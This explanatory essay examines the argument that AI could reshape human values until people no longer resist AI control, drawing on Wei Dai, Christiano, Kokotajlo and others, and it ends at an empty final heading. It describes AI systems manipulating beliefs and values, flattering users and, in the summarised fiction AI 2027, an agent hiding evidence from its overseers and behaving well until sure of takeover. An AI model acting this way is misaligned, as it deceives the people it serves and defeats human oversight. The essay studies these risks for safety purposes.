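# Whether AI could change human values so that people no longer want to resist it

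## The argument and the terms it uses

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argue that humanity could lose control of AI systems without being defeated. The systems would change people's values until people no longer minded living under AI control and saw nothing worth resisting. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out an early version of this argument in online posts about how human values might fail.

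*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual scenario for losing control of AI as a sudden one, in which AI systems outmanoeuvre people and institutions after a jump in capability or a coordinated betrayal. The obvious safeguards against that scenario, such as monitoring, off-switches and rules about deployment, depend on operators and the public wanting to use them. The argument about values is that AI could change people's values so that they no longer want to.

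### The argument in five steps

1. Keeping control of AI depends on people wanting to keep it. An off-switch does nothing unless somebody is willing to press it, and as Kulveit and colleagues point out, even collecting taxes relies on widespread voluntary compliance. Whose willingness counts, a whole public's or that of a few people in key posts, comes up in "How many people would have to change, and whether the change could be undone".

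2. Whether people want to keep control rests on their values and their beliefs. Someone might give up on human self-government because it had stopped mattering to them, or because they wrongly believed that humans still governed. "Changed values and false reassurance as two routes to acquiescence" deals with the difference.

3. AI can change people's values, on purpose or as a side effect. A personalised assistant, for instance, might gradually move its user's preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve them, a risk that *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes as preference laundering. Most of the evidence bears on this step. "Human safety problems: why human values might fail under pressure" covers why values might give way at all, and the sections from "Systems that gain by changing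 what people want" to "Children raised with AI companions" cover the mechanisms.

4. The change can reach enough people, or the right ones. Moving one user is a long way from moving an electorate or the staff of a regulator. The tests of this step are in "Values that spread through a culture AI helps to write" and, again, "How many people would have to change, and whether the change could be undone".

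5. People so changed would not want to undo it. Victims of fraud want their money back once they find out. Someone whose values have changed has no such complaint. The same section on numbers and reversal takes up whether this is true.

The argument needs all five steps, but some are more secure than others. The first two are close to common sense, although the first is easy to overstate, because automatic safeguards might keep working for some time after the public lost interest in them. The third and fourth are empirical claims. The fifth looks almost true by definition, since people tend to approve of the values they hold, but someone who had come to welcome AI control might still have other values that conflict with it.

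People could lose control even if their values don't change and they still want to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could notice they were losing influence and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing humans would use those profits to shape policy and public opinion. A change in human values is therefore one of several ways humanity could lose control.

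### Values, attitudes and beliefs

The argument is about values, but much of the research on AI and persuasion measures opinions about particular questions, so the two need separate terms.

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations and uses to judge whether outcomes are good or bad. For example, caring about protecting nature can affect what someone eats, how they vote and where they go on holiday. An attitude is support for or opposition to one particular thing, such as buying an electric car. A belief is a view about how the world works, for instance that electric cars pollute less than petrol ones. *Cultural and Institutional Factors Driving Severe Repetitive Flood Losses*, a study of the Jersey Shore, likewise classes views about the speed of sea-level rise as beliefs, and home and family as values.

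The car example comes from *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (2019), by Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues. Devotion to nature will lead someone to favour electric cars if they think the cars are clean, and to dislike them if they think the cars harm the environment. In a web experiment with 1,724 people, the researchers described various choices neutrally, as serving a value, or as working against it. They measured what participants believed about the choice, how they felt about it and whether they intended to make it. Whether a value led people towards a choice or away from it depended on how they believed the choice affected that value.

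A change in attitude is therefore weak evidence of a change in values. For example, if talking to a chatbot makes someone more favorable to letting AI systems run public services, the conversation may have changed their belief about how reliable such systems are without changing any of their values.

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because people may keep endorsing a value while its practical meaning changes. Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021) report in *Attitudes and Values* that people in most countries rate equality as very important, although gender equality varies greatly between countries. When researchers asked for examples of equality, some people thought of treating all children alike, others of equal pay, and others of abolishing racism. In principle, a survey could find that people value freedom as much as ever, even if they had come to understand freedom in a way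 that is compatible with AI control.

Attitudes usually change more easily than values, but not always. Hanel and colleagues cite researchers who think that values are too deeply rooted in social and ecological circumstances to change across a whole society. Others dispute this. After the 2008 financial crisis, young Europeans put more weight on conservation values, the group that includes security and tradition. In one experiment, an attack on the value of equality changed attitudes to affirmative action more than an attack on affirmative action itself did. One explanation is that people rarely question their values and so do little to defend them; participants who had first thought through the reasons for and against equality held on to it better.

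Genuine value change leaves a pattern across related values that researchers can look for. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, values form a circle in which neighbours share motives and opposites conflict. Concern for other people, for example, is opposite power and achievement. Researchers have replicated this structure in over 80 countries. Hanel and colleagues describe experiments in which changing one type of value moved its neighbours the same way and its opposites the other way. If a study finds that people's views changed on a single policy question but their values around the circle did not, it has probably found a change of attitude.

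*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies similar distinctions to conversations with AI. Its example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead the resident to believe, falsely, that the site is degraded scrubland. It might press them into the view that economic needs should override environmental protection, even though this conflicts with what they actually care about. Or the resident might understand the facts and judge them soundly, but then submit an AI-drafted public comment that misstates their position.

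In 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, the most common severe risk was distorted belief about reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. That figure counts conversations that could have distorted users' beliefs, since the researchers often could not observe users' values or later actions. A judgment made under pressure is also less than a change in values, because the resident may return to their old view of the forest the next morning.

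### Value corruption

People's values change throughout their lives, often for reasons they are glad of. The objection here is only to value corruption, meaning a change in someone's values, caused by outside influence, that they would have rejected beforehand on informed reflection. The definition relies on their judgment beforehand because, if step 5 is right, they will approve of the change afterwards, so their later approval can't show whether it was corruption. Deceiving someone about the facts, however harmful, is not value corruption if their values stay the same.

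People care about what causes a change in their values as well as the result. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), a paper on the software that chooses what people see online, contrasts self-development with manipulation. In self-development, a person seeks out knowledge or experience and changes because of it, which people generally welcome. In manipulation, another party deliberately alters someone's preferences without their permission. Manipulation need not be secret, since a person can know exactly how a technique works and still be swayed by it. Value corruption is a broader term because it also covers changes that nobody intended.

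Researchers disagree about the standard for separating legitimate from illegitimate value change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that preventing unwanted shifts would require drawing that line. In the online discussion *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, one participant objects that what one ethical system counts as corruption another counts as improvement. The same participant doubts that anyone could work out what values people in a society full of AI would have had without it.

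### Misaligned AI and the point of no return

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a loss of control requires both the ability to undermine control and a propensity to use that ability in ways that conflict with human intentions, although a person could also deliberately direct a system to undermine control.

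Such a system might have a motive to change people's minds, because people who act freely may switch it off or build a rival. The philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that using force would be risky, since people would probably retaliate with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled. Peaceful trade might serve the system better. Bales also mentions economic levers and social manipulation as ways to gain power without force, and adds that the case for expecting human disempowerment then becomes more complicated.

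The argument does not require a misaligned system. A product that does exactly what its makers intended, such as holding a user's attention, could change the user's values as a side effect.

The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer prevent an AI catastrophe, and it may come well before the catastrophe is visible. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that this is the date to worry about, because by then it is too late to reduce the risk, even if no AI system holds political power yet. In one of his examples, developers still have a superhuman system in confinement, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors will soon release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In a third, persuasion tools ruin people's ability to reason together.

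If people's values changed, the point of no return would come when too few people still wanted human control for it to be restored. No visible event might mark that point, and it may not fall on a single day, since Kokotajlo allows that influence could disappear gradually over several years and that the process may already have begun.

Any visible disaster could come long after that point. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a post by the AI researcher David Dalrymple, who guessed that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away, through economic competition, "psychological parasitism" or both, and that human extinction was ten to twenty years away.

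### Losing control without feeling a loss

People might lose control without noticing, and Bales draws on a distinction between two kinds of power that helps explain why. Power over someone is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to achieve one's ends is the capacity to act. Bales concentrates on one part of this second kind, the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do.

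Illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, always disempowers somebody. But people can gain power to achieve their own ends without disempowering anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and also leaves other people more capable. An AI system could therefore become very powerful in this second sense without taking anything from anyone.

In daily life, people mostly notice whether they have the power to achieve their own ends. An AI system with power over people might direct their work by employing them, which, as Bales observes, need not make their lives much worse and could improve them. Meanwhile, humanity might lose its say in where civilisation is going, which he calls disenfranchisement. In the most extreme case he describes in which people still live comfortably, humans keep most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society while AI systems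 build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more familiar, economic version, which they call relative disempowerment. People keep real wealth through investments or a basic income, the economy grows quickly, and the prosperity hides the fact that AI systems make more and more of the decisions.

In those cases people feel no loss because life stays comfortable. A change of values could remove the sense of loss even if life got worse. Drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes, Bales notes in a footnote that one way to exercise power is to shape someone's preferences and beliefs to suit your interests. AI systems that did this could steer civilisation while humans still made the decisions. Bales does not class that as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

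His example of harmless power over others, borrowed from the philosopher Amy Allen, is an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent and benefit, so the coach does not disempower them. If the coach had first made them want to obey, their consent would be much weaker evidence that the coach's power was harmless.

Bales argues that the most radical kinds of disempowerment depend on strong assumptions, including that AI systems will be far more capable than humans and will pursue goals of enormous scope. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and regards the matter as unsettled.

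Whether people have lost control when AI changes their values depends on how control is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, AI can damage human control by interfering with how people set goals, even if it gains no control itself. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system radicalises someone who wants a fair, peaceful society, leading them to adopt aims that no longer serve that goal. That person has lost control even if they achieve every new aim.

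But suppose the change also reaches the person's highest goals, so that they stop wanting the fair, peaceful society as well. Their aims are consistent again, they achieve them, and on the bare definition they are in control. Chin and colleagues also hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. This suggests that people have lost control relative to the goals they had before the change, but may not have lost any relative to the goals they have now.

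## Human safety problems: why human values might fail under pressure

The third step of the argument, that AI can change people's values, needs some reason to think that values are fragile. Wei Dai draws one from machine learning, in which software learns from examples. Such software tends to work well on inputs like those examples but can fail badly on others. Dai argues that human values probably have the same weakness, and he calls the resulting dangers "human safety problems."

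### How machine-learning systems fail

A distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and the ones it encounters in use. The Issawiki entry *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. The robot still works as trained, but the behavior it learned suited the factory, and nothing in its training showed which parts to drop elsewhere.

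*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) traces distribution shifts to selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. Spurious correlation has the clearest human counterpart. A system learns to rely on a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in training, and makes mistakes when that feature no longer does. Similarly, the human taste for sugar is a poor guide to food in a supermarket, though it was a good one when ripe fruit was the sweetest thing available.

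An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that a system gets it wrong. In 2014, researchers at Google took a photograph that an image classifier correctly labelled a panda. They worked out which way to adjust each pixel to increase the classifier's error, then changed all the pixels by an amount too small to see. The classifier labelled the new picture a gibbon, with more than 99% confidence.

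A distributional shift can happen by accident. Finding an adversarial example usually takes a search, although the searcher need not mean any harm.

Both problems persist in newer systems. In early 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted what looked like evil plots. Dai concluded that companies' methods for making AI behave well fail even in new settings that were easy to foresee. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested that the agents might only be role-playing. Dai doubted that this was a separate explanation, because developers probably hadn't trained the agents to make an exception for role-playing evil.

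### Dai's step from machines to people

Dai extended these ideas to people in two posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (dated 13 and 16 December 2018 in the online index *Human-AI Safety*). He argued that the human mind consists at least partly of modules that learn from experience, and that evolution put it together with little foresight. Machines made in roughly that way have trouble with unfamiliar and hostile inputs, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. In a remark that Issawiki reproduces, he compares a human to "a really badly designed AI" that is unsure of its own ultimate values and has passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

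In one of his examples, someone playing a computer game on a very powerful machine discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player switch it off? Does it help to save the game first, if the player never plans to resume it? Does it matter if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Most people have no settled instinct about this, because nothing in their lives has prepared them for it. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, since it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

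Dai offered this example to someone who trusted instinct more than reflection. That person worried that a grand theory of society might recommend killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, and thought a gut feeling that this is wrong would stop it. Dai agreed that reflection often goes wrong, but thought gut feelings learned from a narrow range of situations couldn't be trusted outside it. He came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other.

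If Dai is right, aligning AI with its users is not enough to make it safe. An AI that does what people want will keep doing so after their values have gone wrong, and it may have helped cause that failure. Dai therefore thought designers shouldn't start by assuming the humans in charge are safe.

### Unintended corruption by aligned AI

The first of Dai's two problems is that "aligned" AI, meaning AI that is trying to help, could corrupt human values without anyone intending it. He describes four ways this could happen.

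AI could make human values fail by giving people power or putting them in new situations faster than their moral development can keep up. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, mentions power over future space colonies or vast virtual environments, which might corrupt people's values or might only reveal what they were already like. Issawiki quotes a pessimistic comment that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and often breaks down in someone who gains a lot more. This fits the second possibility, because if someone's kindness always depended on needing other people, power hasn't corrupted their values, though the people around them may be no better off for that.

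AI could also invent options that some parts of human motivation can't resist, such as stronger versions of video-game or social-media addiction. People can give in to temptation without changing their values, as many smokers do who wish they could stop. But a strong enough pleasure might also remove the wish to stop. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who discussed both posts in his newsletter, gave the example of a paradise in which everyone constantly takes recreational drugs with no side effects. People there would be unlikely to check whether this was what they had wanted.

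A third route is the search for what people like most. An AI system trying to please someone might consider a huge number of options and pick the one that person would rate highest. Suppose the person's rating of an option is *R* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is how much they would value it on informed reflection and *E* is the error in their judgment. Choosing the highest *R* favours options with a high *E* as well as those with a high *V*. This hardly matters with ten ordinary options, but with billions of options, a few of which trigger enormous errors, the highest rating may come almost entirely from *E*. The system would then have found an adversarial example for human values even though it was trying to help.

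Finally, AI could produce moral or philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, perhaps because someone asked for help thinking through a question. In more recent comments, Dai explains that a well-meant system might do this because AI learns best where there is a lot of data or where feedback is quick and easy to get, and philosophy has neither. A system might therefore get better at making ideas sound convincing but not at finding true ones. He sees early signs of this in sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and in reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots convince users that their bad ideas are good. However, both are mainly evidence about beliefs rather than values, and a user with a delusion about physics may have the same values as before.

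Dai admitted that new addictions and technologies would cause some of these problems even without AI. But he expected AI to speed up the technologies more than the understanding needed to handle them safely.

One commenter asked why a well-aligned AI wouldn't simply avoid corrupting people's values. If people think such corruption is wrong, the commenter argued, an AI that shares their values will think so too, and an AI smarter than Dai will surely have noticed the problem. Dai replied that many people don't care much about value corruption, and that under some designs their AI systems would care no more than they do. Even an AI system that took the problem seriously might need guidance on a choice and be unable to ask for it without risking corrupting the person it asked. Being very cautious might leave it hardly able to act, but with less caution it might do the damage anyway.

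None of the four routes leads specifically to people accepting AI control. Someone who gains enormous power might become more determined to keep it from AI systems. Endless pleasure seems more likely to make people stop caring who is in charge, and a persuasive argument could push them either way. The possibility of unintended corruption is a reason to think that human values are unreliable, but it does not by itself show that people would stop wanting to resist AI.

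### Deliberate corruption by rival AIs

In Dai's other problem, someone wants to change human values in a particular direction. He imagined a world with many AI systems, some misaligned and others loyal to different owners. Each owner would have an incentive to use AI to shift other people's values to the owner's advantage, even if those people lost more than the owner gained. A misaligned AI would have a similar incentive to make people stop minding AI control.

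Dai thought that attackers would have an advantage over defenders in such a world, because success at manipulation is easy to measure. The attacker only has to check whether the target now professes the desired values or has started doing things that benefit the attacker, and a machine-learning system can be trained using that test. Someone training a defensive AI has no such test, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation apart from useful information or honest discussion. People could protect themselves by cutting off all outside contact, including with other humans, who might be passing on what an AI had told them. But they would also lose most of what helps them to develop morally.

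Measuring whether manipulation has worked is probably harder than Dai suggests. An attacker can easily check whether someone clicked, bought or voted as intended. It is much harder to tell whether their values have changed, because attitudes are weak evidence of values, and a lasting change might take years to confirm. This is the slow, expensive kind of feedback that Dai thinks will hold AI back in philosophy, so the advantage he describes is clearest for manipulating behaviour. An attacker who only wants compliance may not need to change anyone's values, but a target whose values haven't changed might start resisting again later.

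Defenders may also have more options than Dai allowed. In a later online exchange, one participant suggested that an AI assistant could warn its user that a letter was one-sided, or that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite view. The user could then decide whether to read the original letter. The other participant replied that bad counterarguments can persuade people too, so the assistant could justify attaching this warning to almost everything. Reading the counterarguments the assistant found would carry its own risk.

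Dai saw a further advantage for people with simple, certain values. Someone who only wants to maximise the glory of their god, or the technological level of civilisation, doesn't think they need to develop morally, so they lose nothing they care about by telling their AI to block any message that might change their mind. Someone who is unsure what is right could miss arguments they need if they did the same. The people who have thought most carefully about their values would therefore be at a disadvantage in a contest to change other people's values while protecting their own.

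The two participants in the later exchange disagreed about whether many people would shut out influence. The one who worried about bad counterarguments thought they might, because groups often reward displays of loyalty. A few members might gain status by asking their AI to make their commitment permanent, and the rest would then copy them to avoid falling behind. The other participant expected people to want AI's help with winning status, but not to fix their values for good. The values that bring status change over time, so someone who had locked in last decade's values would have trouble competing for it.

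More broadly, Shah didn't see why value corruption deserved special attention when competing AI systems could do many terrible things, including starting wars. He preferred to look for ways to avoid such competition altogether. Dai replied that AI systems might settle their conflicts by cooperating, or even by merging into one system, but that the terms would reflect how much power each side had beforehand. So if the contest over values favoured simple and certain people, a peaceful settlement would favour them too.

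### Whether reasoning protects people

Shah also thought the comparison between people and machines was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know, so they should often be able to notice when an input is strange. He expected quick, intuitive value judgments to be "horribly wrong" outside familiar environments, but was not convinced the same was true of careful reasoning.

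Dai replied that careful reasoning also has adversarial examples, namely very persuasive arguments that are wrong. Reasoning might eventually reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly people to discuss things with, but it can be wrong for a long time first, and perhaps only a few people reason well enough to get there. Instinct and reasoning check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons their way to a conclusion they already wanted, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults were cases of people exploiting such weaknesses in others. He expected these checks to work less well against anything that searched harder for weaknesses than humans do.

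Shah agreed on balance that such arguments probably exist, but pointed out that human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the ones in which it evolved. The classifier, by contrast, fails on images very similar to those it learned from, since the altered picture of the panda is almost identical to an ordinary photograph.

People who evolved as foragers now run hospitals and do particle physics, which is good evidence that reasoning can cope with distributional shift. It is weaker evidence that reasoning can withstand adversarial examples, because physicists don't face an opponent searching for the arguments most likely to mislead them. It is also better evidence about reasoning over facts than about values, because experiments usually show when a theory in physics is wrong, but a society has no comparable test for whether it has adopted the wrong values.

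Dai wondered whether machine learning could benefit from a similar arrangement, in which different kinds of systems check one another. Shah had heard from other researchers that this mostly fails for neural networks, because an input that fools one network tends to fool others with different designs. If people share weaknesses in the same way, asking a friend for a second opinion will not always help. But people disagree a great deal about moral questions, which suggests that at least some of their weaknesses differ.

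### Whether values can be wrong by their own standard

Another commenter doubted that the comparison made sense. A classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong because the picture shows a panda. The commenter argued that no similar fact could make a person's values wrong unless there is an objective morality, in which case AI should follow that instead of anyone's values. The commenter accepted that people's values are inconsistent and change over time, but thought this was a different problem.

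Dai had no formal answer, but his intuition was that a person's values make sense only in a small range of possible situations and give more or less random verdicts outside it. He compared those verdicts to values someone acquired because a cosmic ray struck their brain. Few people would regard such values as truly their own or want an AI to maximise them.

The commenter replied that they would be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than rank them at random. If someone then persuaded them to prefer one, they would probably have learned something about it, which would be a change in their knowledge rather than their values. Dai partly agreed, and suggested that values apply to people's mental models of the world, and that in a strange enough situation the model breaks down before values can be applied. On this view, ineffective charities might be adversarial examples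 for the part of the mind that judges how much someone's actions help others.

That reply narrows Dai's claim. A donor to a useless charity still wants to help people but is mistaken about whether the money does so. If most human safety problems are like this one, they are failures of belief that better information could in principle correct.

The definition of value corruption avoids part of the commenter's objection because it relies on the person's own earlier judgment rather than an outside standard. Someone who would have been horrified to learn that they would one day care only about a virtual world could object by their own standard. But the definition gives no clear answer about situations so unfamiliar that the person would have had no view of them beforehand, which are the ones that interest Dai most.

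People often recognise a mistake too late. A person might act on an argument the afternoon they hear it and see through it only after a month's thought. Another commenter overlooked this case in arguing that either people can't recognise the situations in which their values fail, and the problem has no solution, or they can, and both they and an AI that models them accurately will be immune.

### How much the analogy shows

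Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with Dai that people behave badly on some inputs and that manipulating values is much easier than deliberating well about them. But he questioned how much the comparison with machine learning added, since the details of the human problem and its possible solutions seemed quite different from those in machine learning.

Dai said the comparison had changed his estimate of how common the bad inputs are. He had thought of human failures as something like software bugs, which appear in rare cases. He now suspected that people behave sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define range of inputs, and badly outside it.

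The analogy is too weak to support that estimate on its own. It gives some reason to expect that certain inputs would lead human values astray, but history and ordinary experience give better reasons. How common those inputs are, and how easily an AI could find them, depends on facts about people that an image classifier can't reveal. The researchers who fooled the classifier could also calculate the effect of every pixel, which nobody can do with a human brain. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image models can fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a person and still be reliable enough to be useful.

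In a separate discussion, Christiano sketched a possible fuller case for worrying about value corruption, which depended on three conditions. First, human values would have to be very sensitive to changes in the environment, perhaps because they had become "hardened" against the kinds of change that occur in nature but had much less protection against new kinds. Second, AI would have to speed up such changes far more than it sped up understanding of how to prevent them, which he thought perhaps 50% likely. Third, better understanding would have to make a real difference to how well people prevented the changes. He had doubts about the third condition because most people don't seem to care how their values develop, and knowing how to protect them is of little use to people who don't want to.

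Christiano guessed that work on the problem was about a tenth as valuable as work on getting AI to try to do what people want. Dai thought the two dangers were about equally large, and put each above 20% under certain assumptions about how soon superhuman AI arrives.

Estimates have varied even more widely for persuasion alone. In the exchange about one-sided letters, the participant who proposed the warnings estimated a chance of about one in 1,000 of an existential catastrophe that solving AI persuasion would have prevented. That participant put the figure for failed alignment at 100 times that, while the other thought failed alignment was at most five times as likely. The first participant called these numbers "very fake", and they are best read as a sign of how much informed people disagree.

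### Dai's views since 2025

Dai still holds the main position. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists distributional shift in humans, corruption by power, and both intentional and unintentional manipulation by AI. It also says that attack will probably be easier than defence, though it makes this point about AI risk in general.

Wei Dai has become more pessimistic about human values themselves. The same list describes human morality as often the result of status games that amplify random parts of what people value, with frightening results. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief comments, Dai applies this to himself. The online community where he has spent most of his adult life awards status for careful, sceptical thinking, and he admits that this must look as absurd to outsiders as any other niche status game. In other comments, he says that the vast majority of people lack both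 the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a way that improves them. This makes his case harder to state, because most people's own reflection is then a poor test of whether their values have been corrupted.

Dai has also changed his view of the remedy since the 2018 posts, which proposed the technical approaches described in "Proposals for protecting human judgment". He now thinks that at least one of the AI risks that don't involve a takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting several decades. He worries in particular about AI systems that surpass humans in most fields but lag behind in philosophy. He suspects it would be too late to stop by that stage, unless the systems themselves recognised that they were bad at philosophy and understood the implications.

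But Dai has also noted that AI might speed up philosophy more than it speeds up science and technology, because philosophers don't have to wait for the results of experiments, as scientists often do. This is the opposite of what he has been warning about for years, and he wrote that he wasn't sure what it implied.

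## Changed values and false reassurance as two routes to acquiescence

Someone who donates to a useless charity, believing it helps, has good values and a false belief. People who stopped resisting AI control could be in the same position. They might still want humans to govern themselves but have been falsely reassured that humans do, or that AI control is safe. Or they might know that AI is in charge and no longer mind, because their values had changed. Either way, an observer would see that nobody was trying to shut the AI down. The two cases differ in what would make people start resisting again.

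### A simple model

A small calculation helps to separate the two. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that someone resists AI control when

*p* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, as they see it, that AI control goes badly, *h* is how bad that would be by their own values, and *c* is what resisting would cost them, in the same units as *h*.

Ana and Ben both start with *p* = 0.3, *h* = 80 and *c* = 10. The product of *p* and *h* is 24, which is more than *c*, so they both resist. Then an AI system convinces Ana that the danger is small. Her *p* falls to 0.1, the product falls to 8, and she stops resisting. Ben's beliefs stay the same, but he comes to care much less about human self-government. His *h* falls to 30, the product falls to 9, and he stops too.

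Now suppose that 0.3 was the right figure all along, and somebody shows both of them the evidence. Ana goes back to 24 and resists again. Ben stays at 9 because he already believed that figure.

Ben could still resist, though. Dividing both sides by *h* shows that a person resists when *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. Before his values changed, Ben would have resisted when *p* was above 0.125. Now *p* must be above about 0.33, so he would do so if things got visibly worse and his *p* rose to 0.4. A partial change in values raises the level of danger at which people resist. To stop them resisting at any level of danger, *h* would have to fall below *c*.

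The two routes can also combine. If someone's *p* falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and their *h* from 80 to 45, the product is 9 and they stop resisting. Neither change would have been enough alone, since the product would have been 16 with only the fall in *p* and 13.5 with only the fall in *h*. A researcher who looked only at beliefs, or only at values, could find a modest effect and wrongly conclude that little had changed.

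A rise in *c* is a third way for resistance to end. Someone who depends on AI systems for work, medical care or company might face a cost of 30, and then 24 is too little, even though their values are intact and their beliefs are accurate. Hopelessness has a similar effect. The model assumes that resisting works. If it had only a one-in-four chance of working, the product would shrink from 24 to 6, which has the same effect as raising the cost to 40. (Hopelessness can itself rest on a false belief, so the truth might cure that as well.)

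The model leaves out people who would resist on principle whatever the odds. It also assumes that *h* depends only on values, which the mixed cases below show is too simple.

### Good indicators in a worsening world

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a slow loss of control that relies mostly on false reassurance. He starts from the problem Dai saw in manipulation, that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. For example, it can find ways to get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't find ways to help him work out whether he should. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that society gets better at hitting measurable targets while losing touch with the purposes behind them.

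For example, a police force might aim to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safe. At first it does this by preventing crime, but eventually it does it by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and giving people a false sense of security. Similarly, investors who want to use their profits to affect the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have done so. The citizens still want to be safe and the investors still want to affect the world, so their values haven't changed, but they are wrong about what is happening.

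The same thing happens to society, because looking prosperous is another easily measured goal. People do get richer for a while, and well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether things are going well.

Much of the public is not reassured, however, and has a vague sense that something has gone wrong. There may be strong popular movements for reform, though Christiano expects them to be poorly aimed. A higher *c* also contributes to acquiescence here, because states that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and large attempts to fix the problem eventually meet opposition from the AI systems themselves. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the situation to delegating work to 100 billion employees. After a while people could not undo the changes, because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would be AI systems that didn't want them to.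 Humans in this scenario may still want control back as much as before.

Changed values play only a small part in Christiano's account. He mentions that laws designed to look successful would eventually depend on ever more convincing stories about where the world is going "and what's important", and a story about what is important could change someone's values. But he ends by describing current human values as one fairly weak force among many, so he seems to expect them to survive but lose influence.

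Dai raised this gap in the comments on *What failure looks like*, where he listed other possible disasters, including AI-powered propaganda that makes everyone "effectively insane" and AI systems that permanently lock in terrible versions of human values. Christiano considered these separate from the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Dai thought the propaganda was an extreme case of what Christiano had described, because persuasion is so easy to measure. If Dai is right, the process that produces false reassurance could also change people's values whenever that was the easier way to hit the target.

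### Public acceptance in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo also co-wrote a much more detailed story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as it builds AI systems that surpass humans. In the "race" ending, one of two, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, a system that some researchers correctly suspect of working against them. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

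Agent-5 has an excellent sense of what evidence would make the committee stop the project, and makes sure that none appears. It also makes sure the committee sees plenty of evidence that Agent-5 deserves more trust. This isn't hard, since the committee had already decided that things were probably fine, and a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. The committee members' values stay the same throughout, and Agent-5 only has to keep their *p* low.

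The public starts out hostile. When OpenBrain releases its first widely available human-level system, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. A leaked memo about Agent-4 later causes a massive backlash, including demands in Congress to stop AI altogether.

This hostility fades without any campaign to change what people care about. The economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, and the government is generous to people who lose their jobs. People mock those who predicted disaster because none has come. Later, everyone knows that the AI systems could overpower humans, but each week without an attack makes people trust the systems more. This trust is misplaced because the systems are behaving well only until they are sure of winning.

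Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid assuming that a superintelligent AI could convince anyone of anything. In their story, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics extremely well, and they think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist.

Meanwhile, people have more and more to lose by resisting. For senior officials, losing Agent-5 would be like having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. By 2029 AI systems are so entrenched in political institutions that most people wouldn't try to resist. Most of those who are still scared or unhappy choose the new "hyper-entertainment" over posting angry messages.

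A few details could be read as changes in values. Suspicious people often "mellow out" after long conversations with Agent-5, which is "lovable and wise". They might have accepted its account of the facts, become fond of it, or stopped caring about human control, and the scenario doesn't specify which. The entertainment might also have dulled people's interest in who governs them. But the plot would work without any change in values. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its victims presumably valued their lives as much as people do now. They had accepted AI control because they were badly wrong about what the AI would do.

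Both scenarios are fictional, so they can't show that either route is likely. But they illustrate how false reassurance and the growing drawbacks of resistance could be enough to make people acquiesce, even if their values don't change.

### When beliefs and values mix

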